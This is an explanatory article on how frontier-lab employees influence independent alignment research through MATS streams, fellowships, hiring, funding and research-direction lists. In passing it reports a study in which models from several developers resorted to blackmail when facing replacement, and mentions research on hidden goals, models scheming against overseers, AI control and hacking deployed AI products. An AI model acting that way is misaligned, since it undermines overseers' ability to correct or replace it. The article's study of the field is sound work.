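# How frontier lab employees shape the agendas of independent alignment researchers

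## Independent alignment researchers and the ways lab staff reach them

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they don't. For example, they might train a language model to hide a goal and then test whether an auditor can find it, or check whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general AI models. The rest comes from independent researchers, who work at nonprofits and universities or on fellowships and personal grants.

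Independent alignment researchers are not on a lab's payroll, but many have a lab employee as a mentor, run their experiments on a lab's models, hope for a job at a lab, or live on money that came from a lab or its staff. These ties can change a research agenda, meaning the questions a researcher or field works on rather than the answers they reach. People in the field disagree about how much this happens and whether it makes the research better or more timid.

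The boundary between alignment and neighbouring subjects is a matter of convention. Arb Research, which reviews the field every year, counts technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world, and leaves out security, misuse and policy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a safety track concerned with deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and a largely separate ethics track concerned with present harms and social bias. Companies lean towards the safety track's subjects. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate AI research concentrates on pre-release questions such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems that show up in use, such as bias. Alignment research is older than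 Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, so this overlap doesn't show that the companies first led researchers to the subject.

### Why the field grew up outside universities

The news outlet Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces modern alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. A few established academics took up the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it at Oxford in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Until quite recently, most of their colleagues regarded it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

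By the time attitudes softened, universities had practical problems too. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and industry had produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. This gap in resources explains less of the move to industry than it seems to, since most alignment projects do not involve training a frontier model, and Transformer reports that some lab employees have little more access to models than academics do. But Krueger describes researchers who feel that their work matters less without such access, and this can lead them to join industry whether or not they are right.

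Academic publishing was also too slow for researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years, and many posted their results on web forums instead. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, says Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, and he likens three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. US federal agencies had limited interest in funding alignment research, so the new organisations turned to private donors, many of them part of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025.

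Small nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, do much of the independent alignment research. Newcomers often enter the field through fellowships, the best known of which is MATS. Over four years, MATS has placed 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, some of whom work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

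The distance from universities matters because researchers who doubt academia get fewer corrections from it and are more likely to take their cues from the labs. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with researchers in AI safety and ethics, contains hints of both habits. One interviewee suspected "some prejudice" in the safety community against traditional academic work. Another objected that everyone assumes the labs have the best scientists and therefore know what they are talking about. These are two people's impressions, though they fit the history.

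### How many people, and how many of them at labs

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so estimates rely on staff counts at organisations that specialise in AI safety. There were about 620 full-time technical staff in a September 2025 tally from public websites, roughly 530 of them outside the frontier labs. The figure of 90 inside the labs was almost certainly an undercount.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gives a better figure for the labs in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to the summary of the column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Replacing 90 with 373 brings the field to about 900 full-time people, roughly four in ten of them at labs.

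This estimate is rough, and the labs' share is the less certain part. Olson did not publish a method, and the count may include policy or content-moderation staff who do no alignment research. The website tally leaves out academics who work on alignment but don't belong to a safety organisation. Both errors would make the labs' share look too large. A broader definition of alignment work would raise that share. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models' outputs by the teams that turn a raw model into a product. If all of them count, the labs employ at least half the field.

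The companies could settle the matter but have not. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked each company how many technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

Under a broad definition of AI safety research, specialists make up a very small share of authors. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, finds 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with a US author between 2019 and 2024, and puts them at 21 per cent of the world total. That implies more than 50,000 articles, far more than 900 specialists could have written. Most of the people who wrote them have probably never had a mentor at a lab, so claims about lab influence on "the field" usually concern the small specialist community and should not be extended to everyone who publishes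 on safety.

### From idea to project

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wonders whether a company's chatbot is less candid about that company than about its competitors. To turn this question into a paper, she needs the skill to test it, access to a suitable model, money to live on, and some prospect that the result will help her career. Lab staff can help or hinder her with each of these, and also earlier, when she is forming the idea.

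Independent researchers get ideas from conversation as much as from reading, and lab staff know of failures that nobody has written up. A remark over lunch can start a project or end one. Lab employees also train many newcomers and hire some of them. A researcher who takes a lab job may then drop the question about candour, even if nobody else was going to ask it.

Researchers also need model access, which ranges from permission to send a model text to permission to retrain it or inspect its internals. Our postdoc can find out whether the chatbot is less candid by sending it text, but needs deeper access to find out why. Anthropic, for one, keeps deeper access for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", a phrase the Future of Life Institute quotes. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify.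 The postdoc could study one of these instead, but it would not explain the behaviour of another company's chatbot.

Companies pay for some outside work directly. Anthropic offers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000, to researchers on safety topics it considers high priority. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, an independent research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. Individual employees give money too.

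People think ahead about their careers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) raises the concern that industry's incentives can influence which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through papers before publication, and that researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should put in the time. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. He was talking about employees. Outsiders who hope to join a lab could make the same calculation, but his account isn't evidence that they do.

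Because a project needs all of these things, mild pressures can add up. If an awkward question had 80 per cent of a neutral question's chance at each of the five points, and the points were independent, its chance of becoming a paper would be 0.8⁵, or about a third of the neutral question's. The 80 per cent is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a field could lose most of its awkward projects without anyone forbidding one. A second source of money or access helps by removing the disadvantage at that point. A fellowship has the opposite effect because it ties several points together. A MATS fellow gets a mentor, a stipend and a computing budget in one package, so a single relationship can affect nearly every point.

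### The question and the answer

All of this concerns which questions researchers ask, which is a separate problem from bias in their answers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways technology companies affect the science of their own products, and the two problems are clearly distinct in its examples.

They illustrate bias in the answer by comparing the statistical standards in different studies of Facebook. When researchers at its parent company, Meta, measured benefits to well-being, they accepted a result as significant if it had less than a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election applied stricter corrections. One of these studies found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The probability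 of this result arising by chance was 1.5 per cent before correction and 7.6 per cent after it. The study treated the effect as not significant, though it would have passed the test used for the benefits, so the choice of threshold largely determined the conclusion.

A company can influence which questions get studied without interfering in anyone's research. In what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection", a company finds sincere scientists whose views and methods already suit it, funds them, and leaves them alone. They publish more, win promotion and train students in the same approach. Even if every paper is correct, the literature as a whole tilts toward work that suits the company, because scientists who would have asked other questions had less money and fewer students.

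Replicating studies and registering their plans in advance can expose biased answers, but neither helps when a question is never studied, because there is no paper to check. Most of the examples in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* come from social media, tobacco and oil, so they show what can happen to a field that depends on an industry, not that it has happened in alignment.

### Knowledge transfer and agenda capture

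The hopeful reading of lab influence is knowledge transfer, in which lab staff teach outsiders skills, unpublished know-how and judgement about which problems matter. The worried reading is agenda capture, in which dependence on the labs makes outsiders less able or willing to pursue questions that could hurt the labs' interests. A case can involve either, both or neither. The following cases are invented.

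- **Knowledge transfer alone:** A mentor at a lab tells a fellow that a popular lie-detection method breaks down on larger models, which nobody has published. She drops it and spends the months she has saved on a paper showing that the mentor's own company misses cheating by its models.
- **Agenda capture alone:** A nonprofit runs on free model use from a lab and learns nothing from the lab's staff. Its director shelves a study of the lab's broken promises because the arrangement comes up for renewal in spring.
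- **Both:** A student learns from a lab mentor how to test monitoring systems, becomes good at it, and then tests every company's system except the one where he hopes to work.
- **Neither:** A lecturer on a university salary switches topic because a lab's name has made the new one fashionable. She has no dealings with the lab and needs nothing from it.

The lecturer's agenda has still moved, so a shift in topics towards the labs' interests is not enough to establish capture. Judgement is the hardest item to classify. When a mentor says that a project is not worth doing, the advice may rest on experiments the outsider has never seen, or on a worldview that people at that company easily adopt, and the mentor may not know which. The useful test is whether the outsider would have dropped the project on the same information if she had needed nothing from the lab. Outside observers can rarely apply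 that test to a single case.

### Companies and their employees

"The labs" can mean a company or the people who work there. A company acts through policy, grants and terms of use. Someone approved these, they are usually written down, and the company can change them. Employees act as individuals when they mentor, donate their own money or talk to friends. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. These connections were not company decisions, and a company could not easily undo them.

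An employee's advice need not follow the employer's interest. Many lab researchers came from the same small community as the outsiders they advise and share its concerns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on", a remark that Arb Research quotes as a warning against treating the company as a single agent. But employees work on one company's problems every day and may own its shares, so they can bring its outlook to a conversation without being told to.

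Some arrangements combine the two, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the company funds fellows and its employees mentor them for four months. A fellow might avoid a topic because it isn't on the programme's list of research areas, because a mentor isn't interested in it, or because they guess that working on it would hurt their chances of being hired. Each reason would call for a different remedy. The Future of Life Institute examined nine developers and found formal mentoring of outside safety researchers at only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

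## Mentorship and the choice of projects

A fellowship usually lasts three or four months, which leaves little time to look for a research question. Fellows often start from an idea their mentor already had, so a mentor's job at a lab could affect what the fellow studies. MATS divides its places into streams, each with one mentor or a team of mentors, and each stream gives fellows projects in its own way.

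### From pitch to project

Anthropic's employees share a single MATS stream. *Anthropic*, the stream's public description, lists eleven mentors, and candidates apply to all of them with one application. The programme begins with a session where mentors pitch projects they would like to supervise. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out, for instance with small experiments that might expose a fatal problem early, before submitting their preferences. The stream assigns projects from the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other mentors can join as co-mentors.

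The primary mentor is also the "main decision-maker on key milestones for the project", according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* announcement. Fellows therefore have most of their power in the first week, when they can turn down projects that don't interest them. After that, the mentor makes the final decisions about the project's direction.

Fellows may also pitch projects. Suppose the postdoctoral researcher who wonders whether a chatbot is less candid about its own maker joins this stream and proposes her question. It is fairly close to the interests of the mentors, one of whom, Samuel Marks, leads a team working on detecting when language models lie. But she would probably need an Anthropic employee to spend months supervising a comparison in which Anthropic's product might do badly. Some employees might be glad to do that. MATS doesn't publish how many fellows pitch their own projects or how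 many of those projects go ahead.

The trial week probably favours ideas that show promise within days, whoever proposed them. The choice can also outlast the programme, since MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and more than 80 per cent of fellows who apply receive one. A fellow who stays with the same project could spend about 15 months on a topic they picked after a week.

MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* describes an earlier form of the stream, in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other safety organisations pitched at the same session. A fellow could end up with a primary mentor who worked at neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The current description lists only Anthropic mentors and no longer mentions outside pitchers.

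The Anthropic Fellows Program, which the company runs, works in much the same way. For its next cohorts, Anthropic offers each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and work closely with their mentors to shape it. Anthropic also says the research questions should be "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities", a condition that MATS does not state for its Anthropic stream. This may change little in practice, because employees who pitch to MATS fellows presumably draw on the same work. A larger difference is that a MATS applicant who dislikes the sound of Anthropic's research can apply to other streams, while a fellow in the company's own programme can choose only among Anthropic's researchers.

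When Anthropic announced the first cohort of its fellows programme, for 10 to 15 people, it wrote that past collaborations with outsiders had shown it could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities" by supporting newcomers. It also wanted a greater diversity of perspectives in the field. More than 200 people have since taken part. Extending the company's agenda is thus a stated purpose of the programme. This is a disadvantage for fellows who arrived with a different question, though not for someone who came to study deceptive models and gets to study them. Nobody has counted how many fellows arrived with a different question.

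### Streams at another lab and outside the labs

David Lindner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives fellows less say over their projects than Anthropic's mentors do. MATS's *David Lindner*, the description of his stream, lists predefined projects on subjects such as monitoring AI systems and testing whether they can scheme against their overseers. Fellows can refine these projects and work on them in teams of two or three, but Lindner warns applicants that "you should not expect to work on your own research idea during MATS". A later version of the stream, described in MATS's *Google DeepMind*, also starts from a list, with a primary mentor for each project.

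Outside the labs, Redwood Research's stream is about as directive. Its mentors assign projects by default, though MATS's *Redwood Research* says they are open to pitches. Going by the written descriptions, then, a fellow has more choice with Anthropic than with Redwood.

Other outside mentors vary just as widely. One cybersecurity stream sets the project's direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, settles on a project with each fellow in light of its own research goals. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered "wide latitude", subject to the mentor's agreement. An academic mentor listed by MATS develops ideas jointly with fellows where their interests and skills overlap. MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort and found that mentors most often shaped a fellow's research, while some assigned a topic or offered a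 list.

It is therefore normal for fellowship mentors to choose the topic, and this alone is not a sign of lab influence. If lab mentors have a distinctive effect, it must come from the topics they list. Anthropic's list overlaps heavily with Redwood's, which does not fit well with a simple story of capture. Both include model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, and AI control, a set of techniques meant to prevent catastrophe even if an AI system tries to subvert them. Redwood counts the original control paper among its representative work, and at least one of Anthropic's mentors, Fabien Roger, used to work there. On AI control, the influence seems to have run from an outside group to a lab.

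The Anthropic stream's main research areas all concern the behaviour, oversight or security of models, not the conduct of the companies that make them. Redwood's don't cover company conduct either, so the omission may reflect what technical researchers like to work on. Some of the work offered elsewhere in MATS is more confrontational. A mentor in its empirical track wants to hack AI products already in use to "force companies to invest in alignment techniques" that would fix the underlying weaknesses.

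### How MATS chooses its mentors

Researchers need MATS's approval before they can propose projects to its fellows. Filan and Kidd explain in *MATS mentor selection* how the programme chose mentors for winter 2024–25. The 87 applicants asked for a total of 223 fellows, in a cohort of about 80. To judge the applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and recruited 12. The advisors came from safety nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of frontier labs.

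At least three advisors rated each application, except one that arrived late. MATS generally accepted researchers with an average rating of 7 out of 10 or higher. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 who would make the research more varied, partly to offset what it called "potential lingering biases" among the advisors. It considered conflicts of interest as well. Compared with the applicants, a larger share of the accepted researchers worked on evaluations, oversight and control, and a smaller share worked on interpretability.

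Filan and Kidd call this arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. Lab employees can be both advisors, who rate other researchers' applications, and mentors, who supervise fellows. A single advisor has limited influence because the median application had four raters. But averaging the ratings does not correct for preferences that several advisors share, and the main protection against those is the places for mentors with middling scores.

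Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection the scheme needs. MATS broke down the advisors by research field, but not by employer. One reader of the post complained that such aggregate figures gave outsiders too little information to audit the chain, and suggested publishing names. MATS answered that anonymity made ratings more honest, as in academic peer review, but later named some of the advisors.

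### From 2,200 applicants to 120 offers

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received an offer, or one in eighteen. These figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data, so they deserve some caution, but they fit the cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement. Competition had grown quickly since the previous cohort, which drew 1,296 completed applications according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

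Applicants first described their background and picked broad research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against set criteria. In the empirical track, for people who run experiments on models, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS also multiplied the research-skills part of the score by 1 if an applicant's experience matched the streams they were applying to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. For example, a hypothetical applicant with 8 out of 10 on everything would keep a score of 8 with matching experience but fall to 6.4 with distant experience. This is a sensible way to find people who can start work quickly, but it also means that the mentors' existing agendas affect selection before any mentor has read an application.

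The top 600 or so by this score then applied to particular streams. Elsewhere the analysis gives a figure of 1,059 people at that stage, perhaps because the smaller figure covers only the empirical track. Each stream ranked its applicants, and MATS made offers to those near the top. In earlier years, streams reviewed their own applicants from the start, so under the central review mentors did less of the sorting but still made the final ranking.

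Streams working on control and oversight favour software engineering and soft skills, while interpretability streams favour mathematics and research skills. The Anthropic stream wants "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", and Redwood asks for much the same. Someone whose research question requires interviews with company staff or months of reading is unlikely to rank high with either.

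Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, runs a separate selection process, described in his call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*. Candidates first spend a period on mostly self-directed learning, then do a research sprint. The eight or so with the best sprint projects go on to 12 weeks of paid research, writing a paper in pairs. This process gives Nanda unusually good evidence about the people he takes on, but it also means that applicants must succeed at his kind of research to get in.

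Applicants to the other streams rank their preferences. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer for summer 2026, 40 (37 per cent) joined their first choice and 66 (61 per cent) joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 18 had no ranking for the stream they joined. Of the other 90, 44 per cent joined their first choice and 73 per cent joined one of their top three.

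That is a good result for such a competitive programme, but it measures satisfaction with a set of streams that MATS had already fixed. Applicants may also put a stream first because of the jobs it leads to. A stream can include several projects, so a fellow can get the mentors they wanted and still work on their third-favourite project.

### The topic mix of a cohort

The effect of mentor selection on a whole cohort is easy to write down. Divide the mentors into types, such as lab employees and everyone else. Let *w* be a type's share of the places and *p* the share of its projects that are on a given topic. The topic's share of the cohort is then

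*s* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

with one term for each type of mentor.

Suppose lab mentors hold 40 per cent of the places, and 90 per cent of their projects are experiments on language models, compared with 50 per cent of other mentors' projects. Such experiments then make up 66 per cent of the cohort's projects (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66). If lab mentors held 60 per cent of the places, the share would be 74 per cent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74).

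The increase of 8 points is the change in lab mentors' share of places (20 points) multiplied by the gap between the two types of mentor (40 points, or 0.4). Without a gap, changing who held the places wouldn't affect the cohort's share of language-model experiments. A narrowing gap can also hide lab influence. Suppose lab mentors stay at 40 per cent of the places while the other mentors go from 50 to 70 per cent language-model experiments. The cohort's share rises to 78 per cent, a bigger change than in the first case. Outside mentors might have followed the labs' lead or noticed that language models had become the most important systems to study, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

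*w* counts places, not mentors, which matters because some mentors take many more fellows than others. In winter 2024–25, Filan and Kidd found that fellows' places leaned further towards interpretability, and further away from governance, than the list of mentors did. Nanda, a lab employee, has alone supervised about 60 MATS fellows, a number equal to roughly a tenth of the programme's 631 alumni.

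MATS has not published the figures needed to fill in the formula with real lab and non-lab shares, but it does partly plan the mix of research topics. Before summer 2024, it intended to raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 per cent of fellows' research, based on the mentors available and its own research priorities. Fellows still chose among streams and projects, but much of the cohort's balance of topics was set before they arrived.

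### The argument over steering

After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS's staff and their critics argued in public about whether the programme steers its fellows. When MATS had asked fellows which organisations interested them for a career fair, they most often named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS said this was because most fellows were working on agendas whose leading teams were at such companies. A critic who works in AI policy thought that the research probably drew people to the labs, but that the prospect of a lab job also drew people to the research. The critic added that MATS has a lot of influence over fellows' interests because it selects both the mentors and the fellows. Another fellowship, ERA, had chosen to put two-thirds of its fellows on governance projects.

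MATS replied that it had tried to broaden the mix but had run short of mentors. It had approached 25 governance researchers for the next two cohorts, received seven further expressions of interest, and had four governance mentors ready for the summer. Nanda sided with the labs, admitting that as a Google DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He argued that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models, and that lab teams are good places to learn early in a career.

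A shortage of mentors was a good explanation for the balance in early 2024, at least for governance, but it has become weaker since. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors, and MATS turned some away. It later reported that its acceptance rate for mentors had fallen from 100 per cent in summer 2022 to 27 per cent for winter 2026. Good governance mentors may still be scarce, but MATS now has much more choice over the overall balance.

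MATS itself warned that backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition of the AI safety research field", because a cohort of about 60 was large relative to a field of some 500 technical researchers. The summer 2026 cohort was twice that size, but measured against the estimate of about 900 full-time specialists, the proportion is still around one in eight. MATS now runs several cohorts a year.

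Funders have also had some influence on the mix of research. In 2023 a reader objected that evaluations and interpretability took up too much of the summer cohort. MATS defended the balance on its merits, but added that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". It said it largely agreed with those preferences and was looking for a wider range of funders to support more speculative research. The donors Filan and Kidd thank for 2024 include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several individuals, but no frontier lab. The pressure MATS described therefore came from philanthropists, and any lab influence through funding would have to be indirect.

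In a later exchange about whom MATS admits, its staff agreed with a critic that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about whether the fellow has thought about AI safety strategy. The staff considered this a strength, while the critic attributed it to the job market, in which the organisations with the most money want those skills. One applicant with no technical background had found it very hard to find a mentor who would let a fellow think until a thesis emerged. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

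Mentors outside the labs also want fast experimenters, as Redwood's stream shows, and experiments can settle questions that years of discussion have not. But a programme that selects people for how fast they run experiments will produce few who are inclined to ask whether those experiments are the right ones, which suits the labs whether or not anyone there intended it.

### Publication review of joint papers

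When a fellow writes a paper with a lab employee, the employee's company may want to review it before publication. Neither Anthropic's call for fellows nor the description of its MATS stream mentions such a review. Both treat publication as the normal outcome, and over 65 per cent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. The rest may have unfinished projects, disappointing results or papers that the company didn't want to release, but the figure doesn't distinguish between these.

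The best account of company review concerns OpenAI's own staff. The former employee who told Transformer that review affected which projects people took on also recalled that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was sound. A former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being relatively well insulated from commercial concerns, but suspects that this would be harder now.

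These recollections come from one company and concern papers by employees. They bear on fellows because if a company reviews everything its staff co-author, it also reviews the papers fellows write with their mentors. Review could have a larger effect much earlier, when mentors decide which projects to pitch. A mentor who expects trouble with a project has good reason not to pitch it, and the fellow, choosing freely from the remaining pitches, would never know it had been a possibility.

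Any review at Anthropic has let some unflattering results through. Anthropic fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic now uses the study to advertise the programme. But the study was fairly easy for the company to allow, because it also embarrassed competitors and supported Anthropic's own warnings about AI. A joint paper showing that Anthropic alone had a serious problem would be better evidence that its mentors can propose whatever projects they like.

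## Hiring, published research lists and social ties

Researchers who have never had a mentor at a lab may still choose their topics with the labs in mind. Labs employ roughly four in ten of the field's full-time specialists, so people who want a career in alignment often consider working at one. Lab staff are also the readers whose approval matters most, because a better way to monitor AI systems, for example, does little good until a developer adopts it. Even a researcher who would never take a lab job therefore has reason to consider what people at Anthropic or OpenAI would find useful.

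In both cases the researcher guesses what lab staff want, without anyone at a lab having to say it. Such guesses leave few traces, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

### From fellow to employee

Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program have a good chance of a job at the company. Anthropic reported in an earlier call for applicants that over 40 per cent of the first cohort had joined full-time. By late 2026, it put the figure for all past cohorts at over 35 per cent. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 40 per cent is only five to seven people, so the apparent drop is weak evidence of a real decline. If nearly all of the 200 or more fellows have finished, the later figure means about 70 took jobs at Anthropic. For comparison, Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four labs combined.

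A fellow choosing a project can therefore treat a job offer as a realistic prospect, but the hiring rate doesn't show that this changes anyone's topic. A programme could hire 35 of its 100 fellows whether all of them had wanted to study deceptive models for years or half had given up a different question to improve their chances. Much of Anthropic's rate could be a selection effect, since the company picks people who suit its research and then watches them work for four months.

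Measuring the influence on research topics would require knowing what fellows planned to study before they applied, and what applicants who narrowly missed a place studied afterwards. It would also help to know whether fellows whose results embarrassed Anthropic got job offers as often as the others.

Fellowships that labs don't run send people to a wider range of employers. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, over 80 per cent of the first cohort of Astra, a mentoring programme in Berkeley, now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include the three big labs, Redwood, METR and government institutes in the US and Britain. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, also found 80 per cent working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Its author produced these figures quickly, using AI tools and some subjective judgement, and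 included policy fellowships, whose alumni have less reason to join a lab.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and just under half (72) replied. Of those, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. More recently, MATS reported that around 10 per cent of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. Researchers can stay in the field without a lab job, though a lab job may be easier to get than some of the alternatives. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year, while only 9 could found a new research organisation.

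The same mentors rated how strongly fellows were motivated by reducing risks from AI. A score of 5 out of 10 meant that a fellow might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient, and 85 per cent scored 6 or more. Of those who scored 5 or less, 63 per cent had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Lab streams may attract more careerists, or lab mentors may mark more strictly, but only about eight of the 56 fellows scored 5 or less, which is too few to tell. One reader also doubted whether mentors who had joined labs were the right people to judge.

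### What employers look for

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. It summarized impressions from the interviews and did not report how many people held each view. Employers were short of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, and a bad hire would take up those researchers' limited time. Employers therefore relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from a trusted colleague, which counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

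Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave job seekers similar advice in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said applicants need technical skill, a paper or some other substantial output, and references from people employers trust. He also said Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year, compared with twofold at the nonprofit FAR AI.

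References carry weight in hiring, so lab staff matter even to people who never apply to a lab, since a nonprofit may ask a lab researcher about a candidate. A fellow who shows that her mentor's company has misled its customers still needs that mentor's recommendation, even if her work is excellent. MATS staff found that fellows who had problems with their work could be reluctant to tell their mentors, because the mentors also evaluated them for extensions and possibly for grants. The same concern could plausibly lead fellows to choose safer topics, but the finding does not show that it does.

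Employers most wanted "Iterators", MATS's term for researchers who run experiments quickly within an established agenda. Demand was weaker for "Connectors", who link theory to experiment and so create new agendas. Kidd said that almost nobody hires for this role, and that people who are good at it usually lead an organisation already. A newcomer who needs a job this year is therefore better off working on someone else's agenda. Redwood and other nonprofits also need staff for their agendas, so it needn't be a lab's.

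Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS thinks that training people to set agendas may already do more for the field than training people to follow them. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had turned out, MATS had not formally checked them.

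MATS published the interviews so that training programmes could adapt to them, which gives employers a second way to influence research, before they hire anyone. Interviewees wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases, as engineers at labs do, and to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor. One complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. A standard evaluation could help fellows by making them rely less on private recommendations between colleagues. But it would also grade "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, and a mentor at a lab may recognise taste most easily in questions that the lab already cares about. Another recommendation could counter this by having researchers learn enough about forecasting and possible threats to judge which agendas make sense at all.

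### The labs' lists of research problems

Some labs tell outsiders directly what research they would like to see. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025. The company's alignment science staff often met researchers who wondered what they could do now to help AI developers make future systems safe. Team members described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted these into categories.

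The list covers measuring models' capabilities and alignment, understanding their reasoning, AI control, and resistance to attacks. It also covers scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably judge. Two smaller entries concern making models forget dangerous knowledge and preventing failures when many AI agents interact.

Anthropic calls its published list of research problems a "tasting menu" and warns that it is incomplete and is not a list of projects the company supports. Many entries are problems that Anthropic wants solved but lacks the capacity to work on. An outsider who takes one up may be doing work that the company would otherwise have to staff, though she isn't copying its research.

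The list, like the research areas of Anthropic's MATS stream, leaves out the conduct of AI companies, such as whether they keep their safety promises or how commercial pressure affects a release. A newcomer who relied on it for ideas would not come across those questions. Our postdoc's question of whether a chatbot is candid about its own maker would fit quite well under honesty, though it might not once she started comparing companies.

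Google DeepMind has published longer plans, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in 2025 and a later roadmap for AI control. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that both set out the areas the company's safety team considers most worth working on, and that the team has found them very useful for organising its own research.

OpenAI's calls for fellows are a good guide to its priorities. OpenAI (2026) named safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of agents and severe misuse among the priority areas for its Safety Fellowship, and invited social scientists to apply. The project list in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* is more technical, but it includes conceptual work on concentration of power, which could lead a fellow to ask questions about OpenAI.

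OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that labs are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers can explore and open up new directions. OpenAI's MATS stream doesn't follow this division of work very closely, since most fellows work on something that fits into a mentor's ongoing research.

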